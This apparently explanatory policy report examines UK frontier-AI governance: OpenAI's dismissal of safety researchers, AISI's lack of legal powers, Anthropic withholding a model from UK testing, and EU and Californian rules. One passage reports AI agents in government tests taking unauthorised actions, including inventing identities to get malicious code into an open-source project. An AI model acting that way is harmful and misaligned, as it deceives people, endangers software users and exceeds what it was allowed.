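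Each also had a more specific defence. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and clicked on a sensitive message by accident. According to the letter, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor. He said he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives.

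The two sides' most important disagreement is whether there was a clear rule to break. OpenAI said its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its internal policies "in real time". Dated copies of the rules would help greatly to settle this, as would evidence of whether other employees had done the same things and kept their jobs. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, but they make the facts harder to establish because they delete the record that could have cleared the researchers or confirmed the company's suspicions.

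The public evidence therefore does not show whether OpenAI punished people for raising concerns. The researchers have reason to defend their reputations, and OpenAI has reason to avoid appearing to silence its safety staff. But even if OpenAI was right about the facts, the way it handled the dismissals would worry other employees, because staff who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it themselves. Their safest course is to say less to outside evaluators, including those OpenAI has invited in. The company could have reduced this problem by explaining the rule without giving details about the individuals.

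The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with METR, but it has not done so thus far. OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026), and in November it announced that METR would be one of four organisations evaluating its work from inside the company. The researchers' other request, that OpenAI set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, would take little effort and would protect the company's secrets as well as its employees. The lawmakers who wrote to OpenAI in October asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside safety groups.

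### Why failures are easier to find

Outsiders usually don't hear about it when a safety committee stops a dangerous launch, because there are no victims and few angry former employees, and the company usually has commercial reasons not to mention the product. Suppose a committee considers 50 launches, rightly delays nine and wrongly approves one. If the bad launch causes a breach and the nine delays stay confidential, outsiders will know only about the wrong decision. GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception partly because OpenAI had planned to release it within weeks.

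Some failures also stay hidden. OpenAI figures in six of the seven cases, and none concerns Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta or Inflection. This doesn't show that those companies' arrangements worked better, because OpenAI attracts more press coverage, many of its former employees have spoken publicly, and it has published a list of its own incidents. A more secretive company with worse governance could easily have fewer publicly known failures.

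The cases also come from different periods. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the company had different directors, far fewer employees and no published safety framework, so its failures then are weak evidence about how it would handle a similar decision now.

They are even weaker evidence about culture. An employee told a director about the Indian tests, and two employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring, so at least some people at OpenAI felt able to speak up. Nobody outside the company knows how many others noticed a problem and kept quiet. In July 2026, according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development. If a similar petition after the October dismissals drew only a few dozen signatures, that would be better evidence that staff were afraid than the dismissals themselves, though some people might have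 changed their minds.

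## What the UK government did after the summit

Three years after the summit, no UK law required AI developers to follow the catalogue. The government had said that the catalogue would need regular updates but apparently never made any. It also does not seem to have published a comparison of the seven company responses with the 42 practices. Labour promised binding rules in 2024 and postponed them in 2025, and by December 2026 ministers wanted an international agreement first. AISI tested new models by agreement with their developers but could not require access, and in September 2026 Anthropic reportedly declined to submit one.

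### What the published policies were for

In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, a written statement of 9 November 2023, ministers said that publishing a policy formalised a company's position on safety "to enable public scrutiny of their outputs". They hoped that other developers would follow. They did not mention any check by officials.

The Leverhulme reviewers had already provided some public scrutiny, but they could assess only what the companies had chosen to write. Officials were better placed because they could have asked Microsoft how often the joint safety board had met, or Amazon who decides whether a model is safe to release. If they asked these questions privately, there is no public sign of it.

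The government knew the risk of relying on companies' own accounts. On 8 November Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, told MPs that the companies were in a rush to market and should not be "marking their own homework", in evidence printed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). This was his argument for creating AISI. But AISI's job was to test models, so the companies continued to assess their own governance.

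The MPs also asked why the government had not announced an AI bill that week. Mian replied that the government had seen no evidence that existing regulators, such as those for data protection and competition, lacked the powers they needed. He said the gap was in safety, where the government was investing in AISI. His answer was reasonable for the use of AI in particular industries but weak for frontier developers, because AISI had expertise but no legal powers.

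In January 2026, the UK government's page for the catalogue showed no updates since 27 October 2023, and a notice there attributed the paper to the Sunak government. The page for the company responses still had the same date in June 2026, although Anthropic and OpenAI had long since replaced the policies they described there. DSIT may have lost interest after May 2024, when companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish their own safety frameworks. Those promises gave readers more policies to assess without providing a newer guide for doing so.

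### Binding rules, promised and postponed

The Sunak government had promised to reply to the White Paper consultation by the end of 2023 but did not do so until February 2024. In DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), ministers called voluntary measures "right today" but expected that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured". They set out a case for binding requirements on the few companies developing the most capable general-purpose models, but did not commit to a date.

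They did attach conditions. The government would consider legislating only if:

- it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- new rules could reduce those risks without unduly harming innovation and competition.

To apply the first condition, ministers needed to know whether companies were keeping to voluntary measures. An obvious way to find out was to compare the companies' responses with the catalogue, and then with what the companies did. Without a check like this, ministers had little basis for deciding whether the condition was met.

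Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, quotes Labour's 2024 manifesto, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning the election, Labour undertook only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the laws the new government planned to pass.

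In June 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill by at least a year because the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted a more comprehensive one that also covered copyright. A month later an MP asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. The government replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This repeated the approach of the 2023 White Paper and left the same gap in regulating the companies that train the models.

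The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 listed 37 bills, none of them on frontier AI. According to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the closest was a bill to let businesses test new products, including AI, under temporarily relaxed rules. Two weeks earlier, Parliament had completed the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which makes it an offence for individuals or companies to make or supply AI tools designed to produce sexual images of children. Parliament could therefore pass binding rules on AI when the harm was specific and nobody defended it. Rules on how a company should govern itself are harder to agree on because they are meant to prevent harms that have not happened yet.

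By the autumn Andy Burnham was prime minister, and AI agents had broken into real systems. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported on 8 October that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that the government could not rely on developers alone to judge and control their models' dangers, a similar point to one Mian had made three years earlier.

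This time the government proposed a legal power, in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill tabled on 19 October. The bill mainly concerns essential services such as energy and health. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the purpose as learning how AI security incidents occur and preventing repeats, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith's (2026) opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* opposes what is probably the same clause, but describes a much broader power. On Smith's reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. The law could apply to a developer if, for instance, an energy company relied on its model.

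The two descriptions are compatible, since a government can take a broad power for a narrow purpose. Even a broad power of this kind would concern cyber security, so it would not oblige a developer to have its board approve a safety policy or to name the person accountable for a release. The bill had still not passed at the end of November.

On 30 November Burnham called for an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails. One is that developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and another is that independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. DSIT had already asked companies for incident reports and external verification in 2023.

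The government would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated UK AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models.

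### What AISI could and could not require

AISI could not require developers to do anything. Its access to their models depended on the agreement from the summit's second day, in which nine companies said they would let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. Matt Clifford, who had helped negotiate the agreement, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it was not a law and that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had made it in good faith.

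AISI did not ask for the model weights because, as Clifford explained, it needed to test a model only in the form the public would use. It asked the companies not to use its test questions in later versions of their models, which could otherwise learn the questions and pass without being any safer. If AISI found a serious danger, it could tell the company and advise ministers, but it could not delay the release. It also had no right to see a company's minutes or question the people who had approved a model.

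Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that the same committee was concerned that AISI had been unable to test some models before release. But by September 2025 Anthropic was cooperating closely, giving government researchers versions from several stages of development, configurations that were not public, and internal security information, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic then changed its defences because of what the researchers found.

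### Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI for testing beforehand, although it had given access to similar American organisations. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) noted that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office did not confirm the report, but said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

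AISI had good reason to want access to this model. Mythos 5.1 could do sensitive work in cyber security and biology that Anthropic blocked in Fable 5.1, the version on general sale. Ticong reported that weeks earlier AISI had found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by the previous model, Mythos 5. In one case an agent invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept its malicious code. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic reported that severely harmful actions fell from about 80% of simulation runs with Mythos 5 to 30% with Mythos 5.1, but AISI could not check this improvement before release.

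It is unclear why Anthropic treated this model differently. After the unauthorised actions, it had paused some outside cyber tests and tightened its monitoring, which may be part of the reason. The US government may also have intervened. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their next models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Kelly's second report (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, quotes a senior US official as saying that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". If so, Anthropic may have been following its government's wishes. But AISI had tested Mythos 5, which the US had also restricted, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or it had exceptions.

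Clifford's warning had come true for at least one model, and AISI had no remedy. A UK law might not have secured access either. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a law covering models on sale in Britain would probably not have applied to it. And if the UK government had demanded the model while the US government wanted it withheld, an American company would most likely have obeyed the US government.

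### The case for voluntary guidance

Speed is the easiest advantage to demonstrate. DSIT wrote to the companies in September 2023 and had six published policies by 27 October. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. California was much quicker. After the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, the legislature took up SB 53, a law on frontier developers, in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A less demanding law can therefore take effect within a year or two. That would have been too late for the summit, but there has been enough time for such a law in the three years since.

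The second argument is that the science was immature. DSIT warned in 2024 that legislating too early would leave the government "unable to adapt quickly to emerging risks". Anthropic's experience supports this, since it has repeatedly rewritten its policy, partly because its tests stopped giving clear results. A law that copied the thresholds of September 2023 would have become outdated. The immaturity of the science is a good reason not to put test scores in a statute, but it has little bearing on whether a company should have to tell the government about a break-in within a week.

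Voluntary arrangements may also make companies more candid. A company that shares a weakness with AISI gets free expert help, whereas one that reports to a regulator may get a fine, so its lawyers will advise it to disclose only what the law demands. The best evidence is the material Anthropic gave AISI in 2025, which went well beyond what the public could see. But Anthropic shared that material privately, and in the public responses of October 2023, several companies left out how they decide on a release.

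Reynolds's argument about access is now the government's main one. Smith cites GovAI research that found that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Britain has no AI developer that competes at the frontier, so losing access would hurt its businesses and cyber defences. However, the figures suggest that regulation has only a modest effect on access. The UK had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. Even if EU regulation caused the whole difference between the UK and the EU, it would account for four releases in every hundred.

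### The case against

Nobody audited the answers, so Microsoft could leave the Indian trial of Bing out of its response. The public learned of the trial from a former OpenAI employee rather than through an official inquiry. An auditor with a right to see the joint safety board's records could have found it quickly, provided the records were complete.

The government also had no formal way to respond when a company broke a promise, so the only penalty was public criticism. OpenAI very probably did not give its Superalignment team the computing power it had described to the UK government, and Anthropic later withdrew its commitment to pause. Both companies received plenty of criticism. Such criticism works best against companies that make precise promises, so it was less effective against Meta, which promised very little in 2023.

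Selective answers were the safest course for the companies. Amazon and Meta did not say who decides whether a model is safe enough to release, yet DSIT issued a press release praising the companies' transparency on the day the responses were published. DSIT could have sent each company a list of its unanswered questions and published the replies without a new law. Much of the objection that the responses were voluntary is therefore about how little the government did with them.

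The fullest official criticism came in November 2026, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs valued AISI's work but pointed out that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation, they wrote, does not guarantee that a company will disclose incidents, or act when AISI's assessment of a model differs from its own. They listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements:

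- definitions of acceptable harm and risk;
- legal powers to get access to models;
- independent verification of safety claims;
- controls on training, internal use and containment;
- evidence of safety before release;
- mandatory incident reporting;
- powers to restrict or halt deployment;
- safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as published weights;
- liability and redress;
- protection for whistleblowers.

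The catalogue has some counterpart to each of the first eight, although DSIT addressed it to companies and did not seek powers for the state. MPs still counted these eight as gaps, which is strong evidence that the catalogue had not filled them. It is weaker evidence that a UK statute would, because most leading developers are in the United States and China. The committee recognised this problem and wanted an international convention as well as domestic law.

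### The EU code and California's SB 53

The European Union and California have both written rules on subjects that DSIT left to the companies. The EU's AI Act is binding, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show compliance with the Act by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed and Meta refused to sign. California's SB 53 is binding on developers of frontier models, places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

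| Subject | Catalogue (voluntary) | European Union | California's SB 53 (binding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | Named individuals for key decisions, as an option | Code, voluntary: named roles for executives, with separate oversight | No named person; large developers must publish and follow their governance practices |
| Incident reports | Severe risks as soon as possible; no deadline | Act, binding: without undue delay. Code, voluntary: first report within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
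| Staff protection | None for whistleblowers | Act, binding: EU whistleblower law covers reports of breaches. Code, voluntary: no retaliation; yearly notice to staff | No retaliation against staff who work on severe risks; anonymous channel at large developers |

The EU code is the most detailed on responsibility. A company that signs it makes the executives who run research or products responsible for the risks they create, and has another executive, who runs neither, monitor those risks. A board committee or an independent body oversees both. This closely resembles the three lines of defence that Schuett recommended in 2022. Under this arrangement, the chief risk officer at the invented company Larch could have taken the dispute over the pause to the oversight committee or body.

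California's SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety framework but makes breaking it a civil offence. Had the UK done this in 2024, companies would have had to keep whatever promises they made, and DSIT would not have needed to know the right thresholds. However, a company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Larch's directors could also raise their threshold from 3 successes to 6 under SB 53.

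The EU and Californian rules both improve on the catalogue by setting deadlines for reporting incidents. But California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly, mainly as an event that has caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a case where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. DSIT had also asked for reports of near-misses. Neither the EU nor California requires a developer to tell a foreign government that is the victim of an incident, as Australia was in the Medicare breach.

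The difference between British and California law is clearest for staff who report safety failures. Britain has had a general whistleblowing law since 1998, which protects workers who report crimes, breaches of a legal obligation or dangers to health and safety. An engineer in London who reports that a company has skipped its own safety tests may well have trouble using this law, because skipping a voluntary test breaks no legal obligation. The engineer would probably have to show a reasonable belief that the untested model was endangering somebody. In California, a similar engineer at a large developer could point to the company's published framework, which state law requires the company to follow.
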